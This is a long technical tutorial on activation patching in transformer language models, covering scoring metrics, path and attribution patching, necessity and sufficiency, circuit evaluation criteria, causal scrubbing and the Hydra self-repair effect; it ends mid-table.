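Suppose we want to know where a model computes that the Colosseum is in Rome. We need a clean prompt that makes the model answer "Rome", "The Colosseum is in", and a similar corrupted prompt that doesn't, "The Louvre is in". We score each run by the logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris".

We first run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. We then run it on the corrupted prompt to get a baseline score. Next we run the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches a chosen activation, such as the output of the MLP block in layer 10 at the landmark's last token, we overwrite it with the saved one. Everything before that point stays as it was for the Louvre. The model computes everything after it afresh, including the keys and values that later tokens read. If the score moves towards "Rome", that MLP output carried information that later layers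 use to tell the two landmarks apart. To map the whole model, we repeat the last run for every layer and position:

```
score(run) = logit("Rome") - logit("Paris")

clean     = run("The Colosseum is in"), saving all activations
corrupted = run("The Louvre is in")

for each layer L:
    for each position P:
        patched = run("The Louvre is in"),
                  with activation[L, P] replaced by clean.activation[L, P]
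        recovery[L, P] = (score(patched) - score(corrupted))
                         / (score(clean) - score(corrupted))
```

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up. If the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into more tokens than "Louvre", we have to pick a different landmark.

We can predict some results of patching the residual stream and use them to check the code. The first token, "The", can't attend to later tokens, so its states are the same in both runs and patching them changes nothing. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the landmark, so copying all of the landmark's token vectors restores the clean output completely. After the last layer, copying the state at "in", the final token, also restores it completely, because the model predicts the next word from that state alone. Patching the layers in between shows where the useful information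 leaves the landmark's position and where it reaches the end of the prompt.

### The recovery score

The last line of the loop computes the recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. The recovery is below 0 if the patch pushes the model further towards "Paris", and above 1 if it raises the logit difference above the clean value. In a noising experiment, the same formula gives 1 when the patch leaves the clean logit difference unchanged and 0 when it lowers it as much as corrupting the whole prompt does.

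The scores of different components don't have to add up to 1. The residual stream at the landmark might score 0.9 at each of ten successive layers, because the same information passes through all of them. The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs are close. If they differ by only 0.1, a chance shift of 0.1 looks like full recovery. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over many prompts before dividing reduces this problem.

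### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any component that does the same thing on both, however important it is to the answer. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching in activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show where it selects which fact to recall.

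Small changes in the corrupted prompt can change which components patching finds. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task that Munigety later used, in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives someone a drink, and GPT-2 small has to supply "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried to find the same heads by patching one head at a time. They missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three in almost every version of the experiment when they corrupted the first two names instead. They suggest that changing the names while keeping their positions shows where the model handles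 the names themselves.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for a first search because such changes help show what each component responds to. To test a complete account of which components matter, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the account covers. The researcher then corrupts all components outside the account at once and checks that the behaviour remains.

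### Noise, zeros and averages

Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it can give different results from a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, similar to what Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak was much weaker with matched prompts. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

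On the name task, the noise probably disrupted other parts of the mechanism as well as removing the information, which may explain the difference. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When a matched corrupted prompt swapped which name was correct, they attended to the new one in the same way. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the recovery score was 1.04 with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise. They call this evidence tentative, and noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since matched prompts gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. They recommend using matched prompts whenever suitable ones exist. The strength of the noise also matters.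 Heimersheim and Nanda note that at a level slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zeros, which often aren't neutral. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later blocks may depend on that vector, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head contributes nothing specific to the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because the original sentences all repeat a name, and averaging over those would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

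Both kinds of ablation are less selective than patching from a matched prompt. If a head represents both the landmark and the language of the prompt, zeroing its output removes both, while patching in its output from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark.

### How much to replace at once

Replacing the residual stream at one position replaces everything the model has computed there so far, while replacing the output of one MLP block or attention head changes only that component's contribution. Researchers can also patch individual neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces and then dividing the ones that matter.

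Some effects appear only when several components change together. Meng and colleagues had restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. With groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone. Restoring them all may also stop corrupted information from passing from one to the next. In either case, a high score reflects the effect of restoring the whole group, not just the layer in the middle.

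### Logit difference, probability and other scores

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a head can add 2 to the logit difference whatever its starting value, but the effect on probability depends heavily on that value. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, moving the logit difference from −1 to 1 would raise the probability of "Rome" from 27% to 73%, while moving it from 4 to 6 would raise the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A sweep scored by probability therefore exaggerates the effect of components that act when the two answers are about equally likely.

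Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads in GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with matched prompts, the probability of the originally correct name was only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to meet their threshold for detection. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

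Accuracy is cruder still, because it measures only whether the answer is right. If five heads contribute equally, restoring any one of them may leave the answer wrong, so all five may seem to have no effect. Accuracy works better as a final check on a set of components than as a way to find them. The KL divergence compares the model's entire output distribution with that of the clean run. It can detect changes that the logit difference misses, but many of these changes may be unrelated to landmarks.

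The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model tends to make its predictions more uniform, which brings the two logits closer together. In our example, equal logits would raise the difference from −2 to 0, for a recovery score of 0.33, even if the patch carried no information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference overall, but they advise checking the two logits separately and calculating several other scores, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

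### Path patching

A patched activation normally affects everything after it. If restoring head A brings back "Rome", A may contribute to the prediction of "Rome" directly or pass information to a later head B that does. Path patching distinguishes these possibilities by sending the replacement activation to only one chosen receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁:

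output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The result of f₀ reaches the output in two ways, through f₁ and directly. To put numbers on this, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. Only f₀'s result is corrupted in what follows:

| Where f₀'s corrupted value goes | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean run) | 3² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| To f₁ only | 1² + 2 + 1 | 4 |
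| Directly to the output only | 3² + 0 + 1 | 10 |
| To both (ordinary patching) | 1² + 0 + 1 | 2 |

Ordinary patching shows that f₀ accounts for 10 of the 12 points. Path patching shows that 8 of those 10 pass through f₁ and 2 go directly to the output. Pearl had already defined these path-specific effects for causal models in general.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in transformers to work backwards from the answer. They ran GPT-2 small on the original sentence but gave one head its output from a sentence with unrelated names. They held all the other heads at their original outputs, so the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. Three heads, the name movers, stood out because corrupting them sharply lowered the logit difference. To find which earlier heads affect the name movers' queries, they sent each earlier head's corrupted output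 only to those queries and let the later layers recompute. Four heads stood out. They continued in this way until they had found the full set of 26 heads.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths, so researchers can corrupt every path an explanation treats as unimportant. They tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. In the simplest version, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head finds the mark that matches the current token. In a small two-layer model, the connections this version described were real but explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on prediction error. Adding paths through other heads in the first layer raised the figure to 48.6%.

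### Attribution patching

Exact patching soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at five positions takes 6,000 runs per prompt, and testing every neuron takes far more. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. Let a be an activation in the run we want to change, a′ its value in the other run, and δ = a′ − a. If M is the score, then

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

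estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how quickly the score changes as each number in a changes. One backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradient for every activation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and later work applied the same approximation to the connections between components.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from a to a′. For example, if a is a single number and the score is M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), the score rises and then levels off. Its slope at a = 0 is 1. From there, the estimated effect of a change of 0.5 is 0.5, and the exact effect is 0.39. For a change of 3, the estimate is 3, but the exact effect is only 0.95.

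Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated these errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. (They are not the Zhang and Wang of the earlier studies.) They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and not from the nonlinearity of the patched component itself. Their correction therefore uses H, the matrix of second derivatives of the final score with respect to the activation:

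corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the one-number example, this improves the estimate for the small change from 0.5 to 0.375. For the large change it gives −1.5, which is further from 0.95 than the original estimate of 3. Dividing the large change into five equal steps and correcting each one gives 0.88.

Both patterns appeared in real models. The table gives the average error for the five heads or other components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

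| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For factual recall, the errors were large and the correction barely reduced them. This may be partly because Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts by replacing one token with a random one, which can change the activations much more than swapping one landmark for another. Errors of this size can change which components a researcher finds. In GPT-2, a head known to detect repeated names ranked seventh by exact effect on the name task, but 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

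Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia 410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score requires the same second-order term as the correction, which by their count takes two backward passes per head and prompt, or ten with five steps. Patching that head exactly takes a single forward pass, so for most purposes it seems better to use attribution patching to choose candidates and then patch them exactly.

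That approach can still miss a component whose estimate is far too low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, reduce this risk by using exact patches to correct the estimates they haven't checked. Because the errors of many components tend to have the same sign on a single prompt, they patch a representative sample exactly and add the median error to every unchecked estimate. They use the remaining computing time for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates.

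The gains are larger for a researcher who studies many prompts of the same kind, because each component's error tends to recur across them. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in the components' average effects, without any exact patches on the new prompts. Learning the corrections takes many exact patches at the start, but Zhang and colleagues project that the corrections will save more computation than this within a few thousand prompts.

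## When does patching show that a component is necessary, and when that it is sufficient?

In the worked example, copying one activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run raised the logit difference from −2 to 2.5, which closed 75% of the gap between the two runs. Suppose the activation was the output of an MLP block. This output can then restore most of the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on it, we have to copy the block's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run.

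### Two scores for the same component

This time we run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the same MLP output with its value from the Louvre run, and let the later layers respond. Say the logit difference falls from 4 to 3.4. The noising score is the share of the gap that the patch has opened:

noising score = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted) = (4 − 3.4) / (4 + 2) = 0.1

A score of 0 means that the model did just as well without the clean activation, and 1 means that losing it did as much harm as corrupting the whole prompt. The score is 1 minus the recovery score of the same run. Here the component restores 75% of the behaviour, but losing it removes only 10%, so on these two prompts it is largely sufficient and hardly necessary.

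The noised run combines a corrupted MLP output with clean versions of everything else that the later layers read, so we could equally describe it as a denoising run that restores everything except the MLP output. Described this way, the rest of the network restores 0.9 of the gap on its own, while the MLP output alone restores 0.75. These add up to more than 1 because the two supply some of the same information. If the sum were exactly 1, the two contributions would be additive, and if it were less than 1, each would depend partly on the other.

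### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the extremes with two imaginary circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. All three have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first circuit C needs both inputs, and in the second it needs only one.

| Component patched | C = A AND B, denoising | C = A AND B, noising | C = A OR B, denoising | C = A OR B, noising |
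|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, breaks | 1 OR 0 = 1, restores | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |
| B | 0 AND 1 = 0, no effect | 1 AND 0 = 0, breaks | 0 OR 1 = 1, restores | 1 OR 0 = 1, no effect |
| C | restores | breaks | restores | breaks |
| **Components found** | C | A, B and C | A, B and C | C |

Noising finds the whole AND circuit, and denoising finds the whole OR circuit. The original paragraph on the OR circuit has "denoising" in places where the argument requires "noising". Transformers contain both kinds of circuit. A head that depends on an earlier head's output is part of an AND. Two heads that supply the same information form an OR, as do a head and the backup that takes over when it fails.

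A researcher who used only one direction could miss both A and B. Patching pairs of components also helps, because restoring A and B together brings back the behaviour in the AND circuit, and corrupting them together breaks it in the OR circuit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines how much single patches miss. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, anyone who reuses this number in an explanation assumes that the effect would be the same after a change elsewhere, which single patches generally can't test. The paper compared single and joint patches in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the interaction that the paper's theory predicted was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when both places were changed at once.

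### A block that is sufficient but not necessary

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found a component whose two scores were almost as far apart as possible. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. Each prompt showed four strings with their answers, and within a prompt the answer was either always the string's first symbol or always its last. The model had to infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. Others started with 90% copy-last examples and gradually moved to an even mix.

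To test necessity, the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average. To test sufficiency, they corrupted each prompt by changing the four sample answers to fit the other rule, then restored the keys and values of the same block from the clean run. The table covers only models that had learned both tasks:

| Training | Task | Accuracy with the block averaged out | Accuracy recovered by clean keys and values |
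|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven at first | Copy first | 2.1% | 100% |
| Uneven at first | Copy last | 99.1% | 100% |
| Even throughout | Copy first | 51.9% | 100% |
| Even throughout | Copy last | 42.9% | 100% |

After uneven training, the second attention block was sufficient to restore copy-last but not necessary. Bruijns and colleagues explain that attention in the first layer has already written the last symbol into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP block reads it.

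The patch could also restore copy-last by removing a misleading signal, even if the block does none of the copying. In the corrupted run, the sample answers all point to the first symbol, so the block may be pushing the model towards that symbol. Clean keys and values would stop the push, and the model could then copy the last symbol, as it does when the block supplies only its average output. Replacing the block's output with its average in the corrupted run would help to decide, because if that also restored copy-last, the clean keys and values would be contributing nothing of their own. The same doubt applies to any denoising result, since a corrupted run contains wrong information as well as lacking the right information.

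When the researchers trained the models to refuse one of the tasks, those with even training also began to refuse the other, while those with uneven training mostly did not. In the models with even training, both tasks had depended on the same attention block, and the refusal training used that block.

### Why a late component can restore everything

Heimersheim and Nanda use another imaginary circuit to show why a successful denoising patch may reveal little of the mechanism. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only an attention head and a neuron. The head, in the first layer, copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The neuron, in the next layer, detects the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

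If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words are all necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head's output brings information about "Nobel" to the second position, but the word there is still random, so the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects everything the head and the two word vectors contributed in the clean run.

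Whether the head is sufficient also depends on the corrupted prompt, even when the network is unchanged. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's output alone is enough, because the other half of the combination was never missing.

Path patching shows the same asymmetry for connections. Restoring two connections, one from "Nobel" to the head and one from "Peace" to the neuron, brings back "Prize". But if we start with the clean run and corrupt every connection we consider irrelevant, we have to leave three intact: those two and the one from the head to the neuron. The denoising run didn't require patching the third connection because it already carried the head's restored output to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that a successful denoising patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, a place where all the relevant information passes.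 A circuit may have many cross-sections.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a three-layer transformer that does arithmetic in two steps. It multiplies the first two inputs and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. Between the question and the answer, the model processes six "latent thought" vectors instead of writing out its steps. When the researchers corrupted the third input, restoring the states at the latent positions recovered none of the lost accuracy, whereas restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. That state already combined the third input with the intermediate result, so the patch does not show that the answer position could have done the calculation without the latent ones.

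In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) applied both scores to much larger models. They gave five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a list of facts and rules and had them derive a conclusion step by step. At each step, the model had to choose a premise, decide whether it needed another, and choose a rule. For each decision, the researchers built pairs of equal-length prompts in which altering one fact or rule changed the correct choice. They discarded pairs whose logit differences were less than 0.5 apart, because the scores would have been unstable.

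Their sufficiency score is the recovery score. Their necessity score uses the same formula on the noised run, so it is *low* when a head is necessary, and subtracting it from 1 gives the noising score. They ranked the heads by sufficiency and patched the top 30 (about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama) together on new problems. Patching them at the position just before the decision restored nearly all of the gap for choosing a premise or a rule, and 60% to 85% for deciding when to stop. Corrupting them in a clean run largely removed the correct behaviour. The results were similar with two other ways of writing out the reasoning.

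These results are strong for both necessity and sufficiency, but the heads act late, like the neuron in the Nobel circuit. Their clean activations already contain the results of earlier processing, so patching them in restored those results too. The heads that read the facts and rules sit in earlier layers and had weaker effects on both scores. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that several pathways carry the same information at that stage, so restoring a few heads is not enough and other heads compensate for their loss. Ranking by sufficiency also underrates components in an AND circuit, because each restores little on its own even when the model needs it.

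The researchers also zeroed the heads selected for all three decisions, about 3% of each model's heads. Performance on the researchers' own reasoning problems fell almost to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell, but less severely. Either the heads matter for more than deduction, or zeroing them disrupted the models in ways unrelated to it, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

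### Restoring a part and keeping only that part

"Sufficient" can refer to two different experiments. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when *only* that component is active. Their proposed test is to patch its clean activation into a corrupted run. But everything else is active in that run too, and the rest of the network still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common. When patching the MLP output restores "Rome", other components still determine that the sentence is English and that the next word should be a city. A test that matched their definition would keep the component and ablate everything else.

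These can differ greatly in the arithmetic model. When Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent thoughts recovered 100% of the accuracy. In a separate experiment, they blocked the answer position from attending to any of the latent positions or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Unblocking any one of the first four latent positions then recovered most of the accuracy, but unblocking only the opening marker did not. The marker's restored state had recovered accuracy in the first experiment because the latent positions could attend to it and pass the result on.

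Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, ran the stricter kind of test on ESM2-8M, a six-layer language model for proteins. The model reads a chain of amino acids and predicts any that the researcher has hidden. Most proteins start with the amino acid methionine, and the model nearly always predicts it when the first position is hidden. The researchers set every component's output at the hidden position to zero, except for one or two attention heads:

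| Heads left active at the hidden position | Methionine predicted |
|---|---|
| One head in layer 1 | 50% |
| One head in layer 6 | 5% |
| Both, with their outputs computed separately and then added | 15% |
| Both, working together in the network | 100% |

The head in layer 1 helps form the query that makes the head in layer 6 write the signal for methionine, so adding up the two heads' separate outputs was not enough.

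The two heads cannot produce the prediction by themselves. The researchers had removed the other components only at the hidden position, so the full network was still processing the marker at the start of the sequence, where the layer-6 head gets its information. When they extended the ablation to all positions, the attention in layers 1 and 6 no longer predicted methionine at all. The circuit also needed MLP blocks in the early layers, at both the start marker and the hidden position. The rate was 0% when the MLP blocks were active at only one of these positions and 100% when they were active at both.

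Even this larger circuit is sufficient for only part of what the model does. When Jedryszek and Crook hid an amino acid further along the chain, the isolated circuit predicted methionine 41% of the time, and the full model never did. In the full model, other components favour different amino acids at those positions and outweigh the methionine signal. So the circuit is enough to predict methionine at the start of a protein but not to limit that prediction to the start, a failure that testing only the first position would have missed.

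### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The same questions arise for large sets of components. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John task include the name movers, heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and heads that detect that "John" appears twice. To check this account, they left these heads intact at the positions where they play their roles and mean-ablated every other head.

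A circuit C is *faithful* if it performs like the whole model M on its own, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F is the average logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". F was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference.

This is a test of sufficiency, but the researchers never ablated the MLP blocks, so the circuit could use all of them. The model could still do the task with any single MLP block removed except the first, but not with all of the later ones removed. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the model's MLP blocks in place.

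A circuit can also be faithful and leave out half of the mechanism. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer. C₁ alone would be perfectly faithful, though the model uses both. *Completeness* is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to remain alike when we remove the same components from both:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit

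The backslash means "without". If we propose C₁ as the whole circuit and choose K = C₁, nothing is left of our circuit, but the model still answers correctly using C₂. The large difference between the two shows that C₁ is not the whole circuit. Similarly, when the researchers knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

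They couldn't test every subset of 26 heads, so they tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role. The circuit and the model gave similar results for all of these. Then they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to K, and found subsets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The account of the circuit is therefore incomplete. Those subsets mixed heads with different roles in ways that gave little hint of what was missing.

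*Minimality* asks whether every head in the circuit belongs there. Simply removing each one and looking for a drop wouldn't work in the example with two identical circuits, because neither is necessary while the other remains. Wang and colleagues instead require that for each head v there is some set K of other heads in the circuit such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

In the example, we would remove C₂ first, which makes every part of C₁ indispensable. In GPT-2, every head passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Minimality in this sense means that a head is necessary once the researcher has removed other components of their choice, so it doesn't imply that the intact model needs the head.

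A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness shouldn't be the only criterion. It left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so by faithfulness alone it did at least as well as the fuller circuit. But it failed the completeness test on random subsets, which the fuller circuit passed. A circuit can match the model's score despite missing heads that raise it if it also leaves out heads that lower it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

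### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which components matter, but not whether the researcher is right about what each one does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The test turns a full explanation of a behaviour into a list of activation swaps that should preserve the behaviour if the explanation is correct, then makes all the swaps at once.

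Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or second is greater than 3. We think component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C plays no part. We run the network on (5, 6, 7). If we are right, we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We can also replace B's with one from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's with one from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes a random permitted swap at every step. The better our explanation, the less these swaps should reduce the network's performance.

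Keeping the 26 heads and replacing the outputs of the others with averages leaves the activations inside the circuit as the network computes them. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations too. A component passes only if the property that the explanation assigns to its activation is the only one that matters. Redwood Research took the replacements from other inputs, instead of using zeros or averages, because this removes information about the particular input while keeping the activation in its usual range.

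None of the accounts tested preserved full performance. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, which the researchers believed they understood, a general account of the three main heads, with details added about how some of them work, preserved 84% to 88% of performance. Adding all the details at once lowered this to 72%. (100% is the normal error and 0% is the error with shuffled labels.) The standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model preserved only 35%. This rose to 86% after the researchers allowed the heads to match three tokens in a row instead of one and let information flow through several other paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar shortfall in the simple account using path patching.

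Passing causal scrubbing doesn't prove an explanation correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, as p and q did in one version of the film-review model, the test can't show which of them a component represents. An explanation that ignores components working against the right answer can also score too high, as it can when measured by faithfulness.

One of the method's creators later wrote that its main contribution was negative, and that it had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. In his view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well. They can both be right, since those networks do a single well-defined task. A low score is still hard to interpret, because a claim can fail over a small error that the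 researcher doesn't care about.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Statisticians have long had separate measures of necessity and sufficiency for single events. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a paper that first appeared in 2000, sets out three of them from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. For a possible cause X and an outcome Y,

PN = P(Y would not have occurred without X, given that X and Y both occurred)

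PS = P(Y would have occurred with X, given that neither X nor Y occurred)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency. The third, PNS, is the probability that Y would occur with X and would not occur without it. The three are related by

PNS = P(X and Y) × PN + P(neither X nor Y) × PS

Let X mean that a component has its clean activation, and Y that the model answers "Rome". Noising starts from runs where both hold and removes X, so the share of answers that change from "Rome" estimates the probability of necessity (PN). Denoising starts from runs where neither holds and supplies X, so the share of answers that change to "Rome" estimates the probability of sufficiency (PS). Patching measures these quantities directly, whereas epidemiologists can usually only bound them, as with direct and indirect effects.

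These probabilities measure how often the answer changes, whereas the scores measure how far the logit difference shifts. In our example, noising lowers the difference from 4 to 3.4, and the model still answers "Rome". Denoising raises it from −2 to 2.5, and the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If every pair of prompts behaved this way, PN would be 0 and PS would be 1, although the noising score is 0.1 and the denoising score is 0.75. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted runs, PNS would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. PNS is of little use here because it depends on the mix of runs, which the researcher chooses.

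*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Pearl's theory to criticise the common practice of calling components *the* mechanism because patching them changes the output on average. The paper points out that other pathways might work equally well, and that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. It recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards evidence for such claims.

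This seems right about averages. A mean noising score of 0.1 could come from a component that matters slightly on every prompt, or from one that is indispensable on a tenth of them and irrelevant on the rest. These cases need different explanations, and only the scores for individual prompts can tell them apart. For a single prompt, though, we can answer the counterfactual question with a noising run, provided we state which activation we put in and which parts of the network we allowed to respond.

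### What both directions leave out

Patching in either direction misses a component that does the same thing on both prompts, and the protein model depends on one. Jedryszek and Crook patched between runs on the same protein, with the first amino acid hidden in one and a later one hidden in the other. Copying the states at the start marker made no difference to the prediction, because those states are almost the same in both runs. But stopping the layer-6 head from attending to the marker did nearly as much damage as removing the head. Patching correctly showed that the model doesn't get its position in the protein from the marker, but an ablation was required to show that the model needs the marker to predict methionine at all.

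A result also applies only to the kind of input that was tested. The same researchers copied the layer-6 head's activations from proteins for which the model predicted methionine into chains of one repeated amino acid, for which the model predicts that amino acid instead. The head's signal had been strong enough in ordinary proteins, but it did not restore the methionine prediction in any of these chains because a stronger signal outweighed it.

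Redundancy is harder to deal with. In an OR circuit, either A or B is enough to produce the answer, so noising only one of them has no effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats such cases as a general problem for methods that identify a cause by whether the effect would have happened without it. Noising A and B together solves the problem when both components are known, but in a network with thousands of heads and neurons, a researcher first has to suspect which ones might substitute for each other.

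## How can a correctly run patching test mislead?

A patching result can be accurate and still lead researchers to the wrong explanation. The best-known cause is redundancy, which in some networks isn't limited to pairs of components that always supply the same information.

### When other components make up for the loss

After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. These heads did much less while the name movers were intact, so the ablation itself changed what they did. This differs from the simple OR circuit, where A and B are both active whether or not anyone intervenes.

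McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They compared two measures of how much a layer matters. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's answer, with all later layers held at their original outputs. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most layers and most of the 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it.

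To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct contribution before and after ablating one of them. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after an attention layer that had raised it was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that adds 2 to the logit would then appear, under ablation, to add only about 0.6.

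The two responses have different implications, as a toy model from the same paper shows. The output is y = x + f, where x is the component under test and f is a later one that responds to it:

| | Intact network | After setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | x = 3, f = 0, y = 3 | f = 3, y = 3 |
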